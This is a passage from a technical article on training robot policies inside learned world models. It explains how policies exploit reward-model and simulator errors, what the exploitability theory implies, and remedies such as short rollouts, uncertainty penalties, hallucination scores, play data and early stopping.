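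The road figures come from about two months of driving by 500 users of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software. They cover 47,047 trips with the first simulator's policy and 40,026 with the second's. The policies only steered, while a conventional cruise-control system handled speed. "Engaged" means the driver had the system switched on, so these figures measure use rather than safety. Goff and colleagues do not report crash rates or how they assigned policies to drivers, and a gap of two to four points could reflect different roads. Still, drivers would probably have switched off a policy that depended heavily on simulator artifacts, so the results are reasonable evidence that neither policy did.

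### When the judge is wrong

In the Doom experiment, one network both generated the world and determined when the player had died. Most robot systems instead use a separate reward model, and its mistakes can mislead the policy even when the simulated physics is right. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot behavior, points out that assessing a generated rollout requires judging both whether the policy succeeded and whether the video is faithful. A reward model that returns only a 1 or a 0 does not separate the two judgments.

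In the group of eight attempts at the drawer, three succeed and five fail. If the reward model wrongly passes one failure, it records four successes. The advantage of that failed attempt rises from about −0.72 to +0.94, so GRPO makes its actions more likely instead of less. The advantage of each real success drops from +1.21 to +0.94, and that of each remaining failure from −0.72 to −0.94.

If such mistakes are random, they mostly slow learning down, because the same actions will fail in other groups. A mistake that a particular behavior reliably triggers is more dangerous. Suppose the reward model passes any video in which the gripper hides the drawer from the camera, and one attempt in the group does this. The other seven attempts try to open the drawer properly. Three succeed, at +0.94 each, and four fail, at −0.94 each, so their average advantage is about −0.13, compared with +0.94 for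 hiding the drawer. Training would push the policy away from pulling the handle and towards blocking the camera.

Reward models pass failed attempts often enough to matter. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdicts with human labels on 40 attempts. The model passed 8 of the 18 failures and rejected 7 of the 22 successes, so about a third of the 23 attempts it passed were failures. Passing an attempt only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false passes.

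Guo and colleagues also found that the world model itself was biased toward optimism. After further training on expert demonstrations alone, it showed success in 11 of 20 short clips where the real robot had failed. Adding recordings of the policy's own attempts to the training data reduced this to 1 of 20, but the model then showed 4 of 30 real successes as failures, up from 2.

The two kinds of error can compound. As a rough calculation, suppose the expert-only world model generates the videos, the yes-or-no judge scores them, and their errors are independent and occur at the rates above. A failed attempt would then pass about 58% of the time and a successful one about 67%, so the scores would contain very little information about which actions work. Guo and colleagues corrected both parts before training their policy, so this calculation does not describe their final system.

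Some false passes come from artifacts that look like progress. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports generated rollouts in which a task seemed to advance because the robot's arm became distorted or its gripper disappeared. The reward model's scoring method can make this worse. In WoVR, a small classifier judges individual generated images, and GRPO counts only the steps up to the first success, so a single image that looks like a completed task could be enough for a rollout to count as a success.

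A reward model can also pass a failed attempt when the video is accurate. *Robometer* (2026) found that RoboReward, a reward model for robots, often gave full marks in cluttered scenes when the robot handled an object other than the bowl it was supposed to move. A policy trained on those scores could learn to pick up whatever is closest.

World models also seem to overstate success most for weak policies, which have the greatest need for accurate feedback. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared four policies' success rates in generated rollouts, as judged by people, with their true rates in RoboTwin. On its fitted line for the baseline world model, a policy with a true success rate of 10% appears to succeed about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% appears to succeed 91% of the time. The excess came from failed grasps that the model showed as completed.

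Reward models can also score a policy too low. *RoboWorld* (2026) gives the example of a policy that picks up the right object, which then vanishes because of an error in the world model. A pass-or-fail judge counts this as the policy's failure. GRPO would then make a correct grasp less likely, and if the world model tends to lose small objects, the policy could learn to avoid them. *RoboWorld* instead uses a vision-language model to score progress from 0 to 5, so the policy keeps credit for what it did before the object vanished. The vision-language model checks the wrist camera's view for generation errors, which are most common there, and judges progress from the fixed cameras.

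## How far can exploitation of the simulator be limited?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines a world model as exploitable when one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. A model that added 20 points to every policy's success rate would be badly inaccurate but not exploitable, because the policies' ranking would not change.

### Why almost any imperfect model can mislead

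*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that exploitation is unavoidable under fairly mild conditions. Scores must vary across policies in both the learned model and the real environment, and the two rankings of policies must differ, even if only in ties. The set of policies must also be rich, roughly meaning that it contains some policy and every policy with slightly different action probabilities. The model and reality then always rank at least one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders.

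On a rich set of policies, the theorem rules out even the harmless case where two rankings disagree only about ties. In that case, a generated kitchen might give two policies the same score when one is really better, but it would never score the worse of any two policies higher. Training there would waste some effort without ever rewarding a mistake.

This follows from the gradients of a policy's two scores, one in the model and one in reality. A score's gradient is the direction of change in the policy's action probabilities that raises the score fastest. If the two gradients point the same way at every policy, the model and reality rank policies identically. Wherever the gradients point in different directions, some small change raises one score and lowers the other. Suppose pulling a little faster adds 1 point in both the real and the generated kitchen, while gripping a little harder adds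 2 points in the real kitchen and nothing in the generated one. Pulling faster with a looser grip then gains 1 point in the generated kitchen and loses 1 in the real one, so the policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair.

Restricting training to good policies does not help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best, and for policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given situation. The theorem can fail to apply to a short list of finished policies, such as ten saved versions that a designer compares, but no known general condition guarantees this.

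The theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. The difference between them could be tiny, and training might never move from the better policy to the worse one.

### The safe horizon

To distinguish trivial reversals from serious ones, the paper adds a tolerance, $\varepsilon$. A model is $\varepsilon$-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than $\varepsilon$ in the model and loses to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in reality. When each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no such pair exists as long as the agent's horizon is no longer than

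$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities over all states and actions. The error for each state and action is the share of probability that would have to move between possible next states to make the model match reality. The horizon is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes each later reward count a little less. A $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

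| Largest error in transition probabilities ($\delta$) | Safe horizon, tolerating a loss of 1 | Safe horizon, tolerating a loss of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 74 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 227 steps |

Reducing the error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. For a robot that acts five times a second, 101 steps is about 20 seconds, the length of one attempt at the drawer.

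A small example reaches the limit exactly. A robot earns 1 point for every step in which it still holds a tray. A firm grip never slips, and a loose grip has a 1% chance at each step of dropping the tray for good. The learned model swaps the two grips, so a robot trained in it chooses the loose one. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, the firm grip is worth 11 points in reality and the loose one 10, so the robot loses 1 point by training in the model. With a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50. The model's error is the same size in both cases, but the loss grows to about 50 points because the robot has more time to drop the tray and more points to lose when it does.

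Most models cause smaller reversals than the formula allows. For two exploitable models of a three-state environment, with a horizon of 10 steps, the formula allows reversals of up to 8.79 and 8.52 points, but the actual reversals were 0.66 and 4.35. A third model had an error of 0.14 but caused no reversal among the policies compared, because it weakened the effect of every action without changing which action was better.

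### What the result does not show about video worlds

The proofs cover fully observed environments with finitely many states and actions. A robot in a kitchen has continuously varying commands and sees the room through a camera, and Wu and colleagues treat any video as a "partial, lossy" view of an underlying world. The paper containing the proofs leaves the extensions to partial observation and continuous actions to future work.

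A neural network policy also may not satisfy the richness condition, because it uses the same parameters in every situation and so cannot adjust its behaviour in each one independently. The argument from opposed gradients still applies to the network's parameters, so exploitable pairs should be common, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

Calculating $\delta$ for a video model is also impractical. $\delta$ is a maximum over every state and action, including situations no robot will ever reach, so a single bad prediction can determine it. If the states are images, two predictions that differ only in the wood grain count as different next states. A model that predicted every drawer correctly could then have a $\delta$ close to 1, which would shrink the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 to two steps.

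Robot tasks often give a single point for success at the end, so a tolerance of 1 would permit any outcome. A simpler calculation works better for these tasks. If each step has at most a probability $\delta$ of going differently in the model than in reality, a policy's success rates in the two can differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^T$ after $T$ steps. For 100 steps and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the limit is 9.5 percentage points. The model's success rate could be too high by that much for one policy and too low by that much for another, so a real gap of up to 19 points between them could disappear or reverse.

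Designers can therefore use the formula to see what matters, but not to look up a setting. They can influence two of its quantities, the length of the rollouts and the size of the errors, and most remedies act on one of them.

### Shorter rollouts

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), the best-known method for keeping rollouts short. Earlier methods often started each simulated rollout at the beginning of the task, so a long task needed a long rollout. MBPO simulates only a few steps from each of many states that the agent has visited in the real environment, so the short rollouts together can cover a long task.

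The mathematics behind MBPO initially gave a discouraging answer. Janner and colleagues bounded how far a policy's real score could fall below its score in these branched rollouts. Rearranged and without a constant factor, the bound on the shortfall for rollouts of $k$ steps is

$$\frac{\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}+2\epsilon_\pi+k(\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi)$$

where $\epsilon_m$ is the model's error on the data it learned from and $\epsilon_\pi$ measures how far the policy has changed since the agent collected those data. The first term shrinks as rollouts get longer, because the real starting states reflect the old policy and simulated steps show what the new one does. But an extra step reduces that term by at most $\epsilon_\pi$ and increases the last one by $\epsilon_m+2\epsilon_\pi$. The bound is therefore always best at $k=0$, which means not using the model at all.

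The pessimistic estimate comes from assuming that the model's error grows by $2\epsilon_\pi$ as soon as the policy changes. Janner and colleagues tested this by training a model on one policy's data, then measuring the model's error as they continued to improve the policy. The error grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had learned from more data. If the measured error $\epsilon_{m'}$ replaces the pessimistic estimate, then after $k$ steps in the model, another step is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k\epsilon_\pi$ is larger than $\epsilon_{m'}$. For example, if $\epsilon_\pi$, the change in the policy, is 0.1, the measured error is 0.09 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the best length is 11 steps. If the measured error is 0.11 instead, the best length is zero.

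MBPO trains several networks on resampled versions of the data and picks one at random to predict each step. A trick that works in only one network then fails most of the time, much as random sampling made tricks unreliable in the Doom experiment. Janner and colleagues report that MBPO learned faster than earlier model-based methods, eventually matched the best methods that use no model, and kept working on long tasks where other model-based methods failed. They conclude that combining several networks with short rollouts is enough to prevent exploitation. But their networks predicted the environment's state as a list of numbers, which is much easier than predicting video.

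Later work kept the basic design. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes practical versions that use about 5 to 20 simulated steps for each real one, with the real steps limiting the effect of the model's errors. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that varies according to where the model seems reliable.

One drawback of short rollouts is that they can end before there is anything to score, for example when a five-step rollout begins with the gripper far from the drawer. MBPO avoids this problem because its learning rule, like Dreamer 4's, includes a network that estimates the reward still to come. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward has no such network, which is one reason that video-based methods usually simulate whole attempts. WoVR compromises by starting some rollouts shortly before the point of failure.

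Second, the starting states need to resemble the situations the policy reaches. MBPO keeps them current by returning to the real environment throughout training. If a robotics group records its data only once, its starting states will become less and less like the situations its policy reaches.

### Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

MBPO can correct its model with new experience, but sometimes a designer has only a fixed set of recordings. Two methods from 2020 deal with this by making the simulated world deliberately pessimistic. *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimization, subtracts a penalty from the reward at every simulated step:

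$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the ordinary reward, $u$ estimates how uncertain the model is about the result of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The estimate comes from a group of networks trained on the same data, and MOPO uses the largest spread that any of them predicts for the next state. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes MOPO as a single round of MBPO on a fixed dataset, with the penalty added so that a policy's score in the model is a lower bound on its real score.

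*MOReL* (2020) instead classifies every combination of state and action as either known or unknown. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version compares the next states predicted by each pair of networks and treats the combination as unknown if any two differ by more than a threshold. A policy that reaches an unknown combination receives a large negative reward, and its rollout goes to a "HALT" state that it cannot leave.

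The weakness of both methods is that a new and better behaviour also takes the policy away from the data. The table gives an invented example with three ways of opening the drawer. The pull is common in the recordings, the twitch exploits an error in the simulator, and hooking the handle from below is a good technique that is rare in the recordings. The last three columns show MOPO's penalised scores, with the best in bold.

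| Technique | Real success | Success in the model | Uncertainty | Score, $\lambda=0.4$ | Score, $\lambda=0.7$ | Score, $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.37 | **0.35** |
| Twitch | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | **0.68** | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Hook | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 | **0.48** | 0.30 |

With a weak penalty, the twitch still scores highest, and a strong one keeps the policy at the mediocre pull. Only the middle setting selects the hook, and a designer without access to the real drawer has no direct way to know which setting that is.

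*MOPO*'s guarantee has the same limit. Its learned policy should do about as well as any policy that stays where the model's uncertainty is low, but the guarantee doesn't cover better policies that go elsewhere. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), MOPO in practice also seems "often unable to recover expert-level performance" even when the recordings contain it. That paper concerns drug dosing, where pessimism is especially attractive because experimenting on patients is unacceptable.

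*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with a learning rule that limits how far each update can change the policy. The goal is to train policies for real robots from fixed data.

These penalties are harder to apply to generated video. Training one large video model already takes a lot of compute, and training five copies takes about five times as much. The copies could also disagree about the wood grain of a drawer while agreeing about how the drawer moves. More seriously, disagreement can't be used to detect errors that all the copies share. Copies trained on the same success-heavy recordings would probably all predict success too often, so the penalty would be too small where they are wrong.

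### Discounting hallucinated rollouts

HaWMPO, published in September 2026, trains a separate network to recognise when a generated clip is unreliable, instead of comparing several world models. Chen and colleagues first replay the recorded actions of successful and failed attempts in the world model and compare each eight-frame clip with the real footage. They calculate a hallucination score from 0 to 1 by averaging four measures: similarity of content, depth, motion and image quality. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions, the current image and the first image of the attempt, so it needs no real footage when the agent trains in the generated world.

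The score then reduces the reward:

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score for a clip, $H$ is the hallucination score and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. GRPO uses $\hat R$ in place of $R$.

The strength $\alpha$ can determine whether training reinforces or discourages a false success. In the earlier group of eight attempts with one false success, all four apparent successes got an advantage of about +0.94. Suppose each attempt is a single clip, and the real successes have a hallucination score of 0.1 and the false one 0.9. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the false success still gets +0.56, so training reinforces it less strongly. With $\alpha$ at 1, its advantage falls to −0.55 and training discourages it. The method does not correct a hallucinated failure, because its reward is already zero and multiplying it has no effect.

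In a small test, people labelled 18 of 50 clips as hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one sound clip, the network would score the hallucinated one higher about 94% of the time, with a confidence interval from 86% to 99%. Image quality alone identified the hallucinated clip only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips in this sample tended to look better. It is odd that image quality still makes up a quarter of the score the network learns to predict.

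The effect on policies was smaller. The table shows success rates in LIBERO after 80, 120 and 200 training steps, with the world model fixed and $\alpha$ at 0.3.

| LIBERO task set | Starting policy | Without the hallucination score (80 / 120 / 200 steps) | With it (80 / 120 / 200 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5% | 61.6 / 64.6 / 69.2% | 73.2 / 74.4 / 77.2% |
| Object | 36.3% | 50.4 / 54.2 / 49.6% | 52.8 / 52.8 / 52.2% |
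| Goal | 48.2% | 60.4 / 62.4 / 64.0% | 60.2 / 60.6 / 61.6% |

Averaged over the three sets, success rose from 48.7% to 63.7% with the hallucination score and to 60.9% without it. Practice in the generated world therefore produced about 12 of the 15 points, and the hallucination score added about 3. On the Object tasks, success without the score fell between 120 and 200 steps, while success with it stayed level. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but a drop of that size could also be noise.

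The best penalty was 0.3 for Spatial and Object but 1 for Goal, where success reached 66.2%. Chen and colleagues explain that too strong a penalty throws away rollouts that are visually flawed but still useful, and that Goal's rollouts contain more hallucination. They found these values by testing the policies in LIBERO itself. A developer working with a physical robot would have to run the same search with real attempts.

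Chen and colleagues also tested the G1 humanoid on putting a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, the WoVR policy in 29 and the HaWMPO policy in 32. They call this preliminary evidence, which is fair, since the three-attempt gap between the last two could easily be chance.

### Better data from near misses

The remaining approach is to reduce the model's errors in the situations the policy reaches. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on near misses, attempts that fail because the gripper is slightly out of position. Policies often produce these, but robot datasets contain few of them, which contributes to the optimism bias.

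The researchers trained a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2 on 35,000 recordings from ManiSkill, a programmed simulator. The recordings cover 23 tasks and include both successes and failures. The researchers made some of the failures by shifting the target positions of successful attempts. They then adapted the model to each new task with about 50 successful and 50 failed attempts.

The world model also predicts the reward. A small network reads the model's internal representation of the generated frames and returns a score for each step, and both parts train together:

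$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}}+\lambda\sum_{t}(\hat r_t-r_t)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting video, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises wrong rewards. Liu and colleagues argue that the second term also improves the video, because the model has to represent the difference between a grasp and a near miss to score them correctly.

The generated video showed the correct outcome, success or failure, in 88.5% of the cases tested, and the predicted reward was correct in 87.25%. In the real-robot cube-pushing task, the predicted reward was correct only 78% of the time.

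After practice in this world model, the policy's success rate rose by an average of 12.7 percentage points on LIBERO, and by 23.4 and 13.3 points on two tasks with a real robot arm. Liu and colleagues then ran the improved policy on the robot, added its successes and failures to the data, trained the world model further, and let the policy practise in it again. This second round brought the total gains on the real tasks to 36.7 and 26.6 points. This is strong evidence that repeated rounds help, though it comes from only two tasks. It is unclear how much of the second gain came from the better world model, because the policy also had more practice.

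Like World-Gymnast's refitting on real attempts, this approach requires robot time in every round and a way to record whether each attempt succeeded. The shared reward network may also be a weakness because it reads the same representation that produces the video. An error that makes a failed grasp look successful could therefore raise the reward too, whereas a separate judge might still mark the grasp as a failure.

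### Letting the robot play

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gathers its data before the policy starts practising, by having a robot arm play with objects on a table without a set task. A vision-language model looks at the scene and proposes an instruction, such as stacking one block on another, and a pretrained policy attempts it. The researchers vary the wording because an unusual verb often makes the policy do something slightly different. If an object drifts towards the edge, the vision-language model tells the policy to bring it back. The arm can run for up to eight hours without supervision, and the researchers collected 30 hours of play.

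For comparison, people collected six hours of data by remote control, including demonstrations of specific tasks. Each world model then generated video from the actions in more than 500 real clips, and its error is how far that video differed from the real one. With six hours of data from each source, the error on missed grasps was 0.080 for the model trained on demonstrations and 0.066 for the one trained on robot play. On successful attempts the two were nearly equal, at 0.084 and 0.082. Play data therefore helped mainly on failed grasps, which demonstrations rarely include and where a policy is most likely to find something to exploit.

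The model kept improving with up to 30 hours of play, while extra demonstrations helped little. But variety alone was not enough, since unstructured play by people led to the worst predictions of how well policies would perform. Yin and colleagues suggest that people vary their play in ways that do not match what policies do.

They then tested 18 policies on the real robot and in the world model trained on robot play, and the two sets of success rates had a correlation of 0.88. That is much higher than the correlations in WorldFailBench, but the researchers had deliberately chosen policies that ranged from poor to good, which makes them easier to rank correctly.

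Finally, the researchers trained policies further by reinforcement learning, starting from policies that had each learned from ten or fewer demonstrations. They froze each policy and trained only a small add-on network that chooses the random numbers from which the policy builds its actions. This steers the policy among behaviours it can already produce, so it has less freedom to discover strange ones. Practice in the world model trained on play improved real success rates by up to 65%, and the policy learned to recover from bad starts, for example by scooping up an object. In the world model trained on demonstrations, the policy began to exploit wrongly predicted failures, and its real success rate fell.

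PlayWorld shifts the work of collecting data from people to robots. It needs a policy that is already good enough to play, a vision-language model to detect failures, and a workspace where mistakes are harmless, which rules out playing with a gas stove or a pet. The 30 hours of play covered only three sets of objects, although predictions for unfamiliar objects improved as the training data became more varied.

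### When to stop training

Even with better data, longer training in the world model can undo the gains. Yin and colleagues found that policies sometimes overfitted to the world model. Small errors in depth or contact change which actions succeed, and a policy that keeps returning to the same high-scoring situations gradually adapts to those errors. Its score in the generated world keeps rising while its real success rate falls.

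In several runs in the weaker world models, the policy learned actions that made no sense in reality but earned high rewards in the generated world, yet it often still worked well on the real robot. One possible explanation is that the policy also learned useful skills, and the situations that triggered the nonsensical actions never arose in reality. For example, a habit of waiting for a drawer to flicker open would do no harm if real drawers never flicker. Exploitation is therefore hard to judge from the generated world alone, because visible tricks there do not reliably predict failure on the real robot, and a smooth rise in the score does not rule out exploitation.

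Yin and colleagues recommend stopping training early on the basis of real attempts, or penalising the policy for moving too far from its starting point, as GRPO and Dreamer 4 can do. Like MOPO's penalty, this one also holds back useful changes. Stopping early depends on noticing the decline in time. Yin and colleagues used 20 real attempts per saved version, which gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a success rate near 75%. Reliably distinguishing a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes nearly 300 attempts with each, so a developer who runs fewer will notice only large declines.

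## What can designers control in a generated world?

Short rollouts, penalties and early stopping restrain a policy during training. Designers also decide what the world model learns from, how each world begins, what happens in it, what the agent must do, how attempts are scored, and which world comes next. The generated world follows some of these choices much more reliably than others.

### The training data

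The training data determines what a generated world can contain, and only someone who can train the model can change that data. A subscriber to Project Genie has no influence on the footage used to train Genie 4, but a robotics group can train an open model further on its own recordings.

A small amount of further training can repair a specific defect. *StrideWorld* (2026), a benchmark published in November, reports that several open world models often stall partway along a route even though the commands continue. Further training on a few rendered clips removed most of these stalls in the two models tested.

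But training a model on new data can change its behaviour everywhere. The version of Cosmos Policy trained on failed grasps, for example, became worse at opening drawers. *DreamX-World 1.0* (2026) trains its model to generate events on request, and takes the common precaution of mixing those examples with ordinary clips so that the model keeps its general abilities.

Designers can also choose which data to record. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) introduced WAKER, which chooses the environments an agent explores to collect the model's training data. It bases the choice on measures of novelty and uncertainty instead of a task reward. If the model predicted stiff drawers badly, such a method would send the robot to more kitchens with stiff drawers. The method needs a set of real or programmed environments to choose from.

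### The prompt or first frame

A designer can request any kitchen with a text prompt, but the model fills in most of the details. A starting image fixes what the camera can see, and the model fills in the rest, such as the contents of the drawers and the wall behind the camera. World-Gymnast varied its training scenes by editing the starting images, which is an easy way to add clutter.

Text and image prompts don't let the designer set physical properties directly. In a programmed simulator, a designer can make a drawer stiffer by doubling its friction coefficient, whereas the prompt "a stiff drawer" might produce one that looks old but slides as easily as any other. Liu and colleagues mention research systems that accept a gravity field or a force at a point in the scene, but designers still usually describe worlds with text and images.

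Genie can also start from real places. Google announced an extension that uses locations from Street View, its collection of street photographs, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. But Google DeepMind lists inaccurate real-world locations among Genie 4's limits, so a delivery robot could practise on a street that resembles its route but has kerbs in the wrong places.

The sample prompts for Genie 4 suggest that getting a particular scene can take a lot of wording. One asks for "exactly 2 adorable pink axolotls", repeats the number later, and ends by forbidding extra legs and mixed species. Another rules out views of a dragon's rider in about ten ways. These instructions may be there to prevent things the model tends to add, though some could be habit. The page with the samples does not report how often the model followed such prompts.

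Independent tests cover other models. *WBench* (2026) scored 20 models on five dimensions, including how well the video matched the described setting and how well it followed later instructions, and none did well on all five. *iWorld-Bench* (2026), which tested 14 interactive models and the models they were based on, found trade-offs between picture quality and controllability. A designer who picks the best-looking simulator may therefore get one that responds less accurately.

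An accurate first frame does not guarantee a stable world. *StrideWorld* compared 54,600 videos, which 15 open models generated from 140 starting views, with the true geometry of each view. All but one model deformed the scene as the camera moved. The worst offsets were 7.3 times those of a rigid rendering along the same camera path. In a generated kitchen, a handle could be slightly farther away each time the robot turns its head.

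### Do actions have the effect they should?

The agent chooses its own actions, but practice is only useful if the same command has a stable effect. Researchers usually test this with camera movements, because software can estimate the camera's path from the video.

*WorldRoamBench* (2026) uses two measures of how well a model follows actions. One checks whether the movement in short stretches of video matches the key pressed, and the other compares the whole path with the one the keys should have produced. In its first-person tests, Genie 3 ranked first overall, and first for physics and memory, but eighth for following actions. This result, one of the few independent measurements of a Genie model, suggests that a world can be consistent and still respond imprecisely to the agent.

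*WorldMark* (2026) gives ten models the same action sequences and reports separately when the response begins, whether the movement stays on the commanded axis, and whether it lasts as long as it should. A single score can hide which of these went wrong, and each fault could teach an agent a different habit. If the generated car always turns half a second late, a policy will learn to steer early. If it slides left whenever it drives forward, the policy will learn to steer right. Both habits would be mistakes in a real car without those faults.

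*StrideWorld* measures consistency by the *stride*, the distance or angle that one command moves the camera. Suppose a model's first few "forward" commands each move the camera 20 centimetres. Ten forward commands, a 90-degree right turn and five more forward commands should then leave the camera two metres ahead of its starting point and one metre to the right. Many earlier benchmarks rescaled the measured path to fit the expected one before comparing them, which hides errors of scale. *StrideWorld* uses the model's own early strides as the reference, so a model can pass with any stride if it keeps that stride constant.

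Most models kept a steady pace while one command was held down, but most completed routes that combined several commands ended away from the predicted position. Only the two models that scale each command by the scene's estimated depth brought most routes close to that position. Depth probably helps because an image does not show absolute size, so the same change in the picture could come from a small step in a doll's house or a long one in a warehouse.

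These tests involve moving a camera, which is easier than handling objects. MiraBench is more relevant to robot commands, and most spoiled action sequences in it still appeared to succeed. More generally, *WorldExam* (2026) points out that most benchmarks check whether a requested action or outcome appears. They reveal less about whether a world reacts sensibly when nobody has specified the reaction, as when a robot leaves a pan on the heat.

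### Events introduced during a run

Genie 3 introduced what Parker-Holder and Fruchter call promptable world events. While an agent moves around, a person can type an instruction that changes the weather or adds an object or character. They say this widens the range of "what if" scenarios from which agents can learn to handle the unexpected. For example, a designer could have a delivery robot cross the same street ten times and add a cyclist on the fourth crossing.

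An event is useful for training only if it happens as requested and on time. *Mix Forcing* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge both. An event scores 1 if the video clearly completes it, 0.5 if it is recognisable but incomplete, and 0 if it is missing or wrong. For example, if a designer requests three events, and a cyclist appears, a van reverses only halfway, and rain never starts, the average score is 0.5. A second measure counts correct responses within a fixed number of seconds, and an event that appears only after the next instruction gets no credit.

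The timing matters because the agent keeps moving. A car travelling at 36 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in two seconds. If a designer meant a child to appear 20 metres ahead of the car, but she appeared at that spot two seconds late, she would be directly in front of the bumper. A reward model might then penalise the policy for a collision it could not have avoided.

The model also has to handle the event and the agent's actions together. *Hy-Nomas* (2026) notes that most world models can follow either text instructions or camera commands, but not both. Its 280 test cases therefore include some that switch between the two within one continuous video. Several events may need to happen at once, such as a child chasing a ball while a van pulls out. *DreamX-World 1.0* lets the user describe roughly where each object appears, what it does and how the objects interact.

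### Gemini as director

Genie 4 adds a second model between the designer and the world. According to Mynavi News (*Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応*, 2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash continuously monitors the scene, breaks a goal into steps, uses the generated video to check whether each step succeeded, and revises the plan when the world changes or a user intervenes.

Suppose a designer asks for a small kitchen fire while a robot unloads the dishwasher. Gemini might plan for a pan to smoke, then flames to appear, then the fire to spread to a towel. If the frames show smoke but no flames, Gemini can prompt for the flames again before moving on. This should make complicated events more reliable than a single long prompt would, though Google DeepMind has not published a success rate for Genie 4 with or without this arrangement.

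Gemini also helps decide what the agent experiences. Google DeepMind says Gemini adapts each instruction to the scene and, between instructions, follows and steers events so that the world develops coherently. A designer can ask for a fire, but Gemini decides how quickly it spreads and whether it starts only when the robot is nearby. If Gemini tends to make fires spread slowly, the agent may never practise with a fast one.

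A more serious problem would arise if the director had the same goal as the agent. If the designer tells Gemini, as director, to make the robot find a spoon, a spoon may turn up wherever the robot looks, and the robot would be rewarded even for searching badly. Dreamer 4 keeps the task hidden from its world model for a similar reason. A director seems safer for creating obstacles than for producing successes. DeepMind's robotics demonstration, in which a humanoid robot, Apollo, plays checkers, would be a poor training ground because Gemini 4 Argon scripts the steps of the robot's own task.

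Another risk is that related models used for several jobs could share the same errors. SIMA 2 relied on Gemini models to set its tasks and score its attempts. If a Gemini model also directed the world and had trouble recognising, say, a half-closed drawer, the same mistake could affect the event, the task and the reward, with no separate component to catch it. These concerns are inferred from the design, as no published experiment has trained an agent in a world that Gemini directs.

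Designers can give only limited direction during a run, because several complex edits make the world drift more. When Genie 4 reached Project Genie subscribers on 18 November 2026, Mynavi News reported a delay in camera control and about one minute of continuous use, well short of the "few minutes" in DeepMind's launch material. Google has extended Genie 3 sessions in Project Genie from one minute to as many as three, so the older model may now suit longer tasks better.

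*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) puts control in ordinary software instead. A driving policy sends its steering, throttle and braking to AlpaSim, a programmed simulator that tracks the road's geometry and the other road users. AlpaSim updates their positions, and OmniDreams, the learned model, turns the result into realistic camera images. Because a program sets a pedestrian's position, it does not drift when the camera turns away, though OmniDreams could still draw the pedestrian badly. The drawback is that people must again write the rules for how pedestrians behave.

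### The task and the reward

The task is the easiest thing for designers to change, because a world model like Genie 3 never receives it as input. They can use the same generated kitchen for "open the drawer" and "fetch a spoon". But a task may be impossible. If the generated kitchen has no spoon, every attempt to fetch one fails. SIMA 2's task setter avoided much of this problem by proposing achievable tasks.

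Designers can also choose any reward, but it works only if the generated world contains the consequences it refers to. Suppose a robot earns 0.1 points for the time it saves by reaching quickly across a table, but knocks over a glass in 30% of attempts. The designer subtracts 1 point whenever a glass breaks. If every knocked glass breaks, the average penalty for reaching quickly is 0.3 points, so the policy learns to slow down. If the world model shows only one in five knocked glasses breaking, the average penalty falls to 0.06 points and the policy learns to reach quickly. Penalising any contact with the glass would be safer, since it does not depend on the model simulating the breakage.

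### Choosing the next world

Even with unlimited worlds, a designer has only enough computing power to train an agent in some of them. An agent learns little from tasks it always completes or always fails, so the choice of worlds can matter as much as their number. An automatic curriculum chooses worlds during training based on the agent's performance.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tested this in learned copies of seven simple video games from the Procgen benchmark, which can generate endless levels for each. For each game, they recorded a million steps of expert, half-trained and random agents playing 200 levels. They trained a world model on the recordings, froze it, and trained a new agent entirely inside it. They tested the agent in the real game on levels that neither the agent nor the world model had seen.

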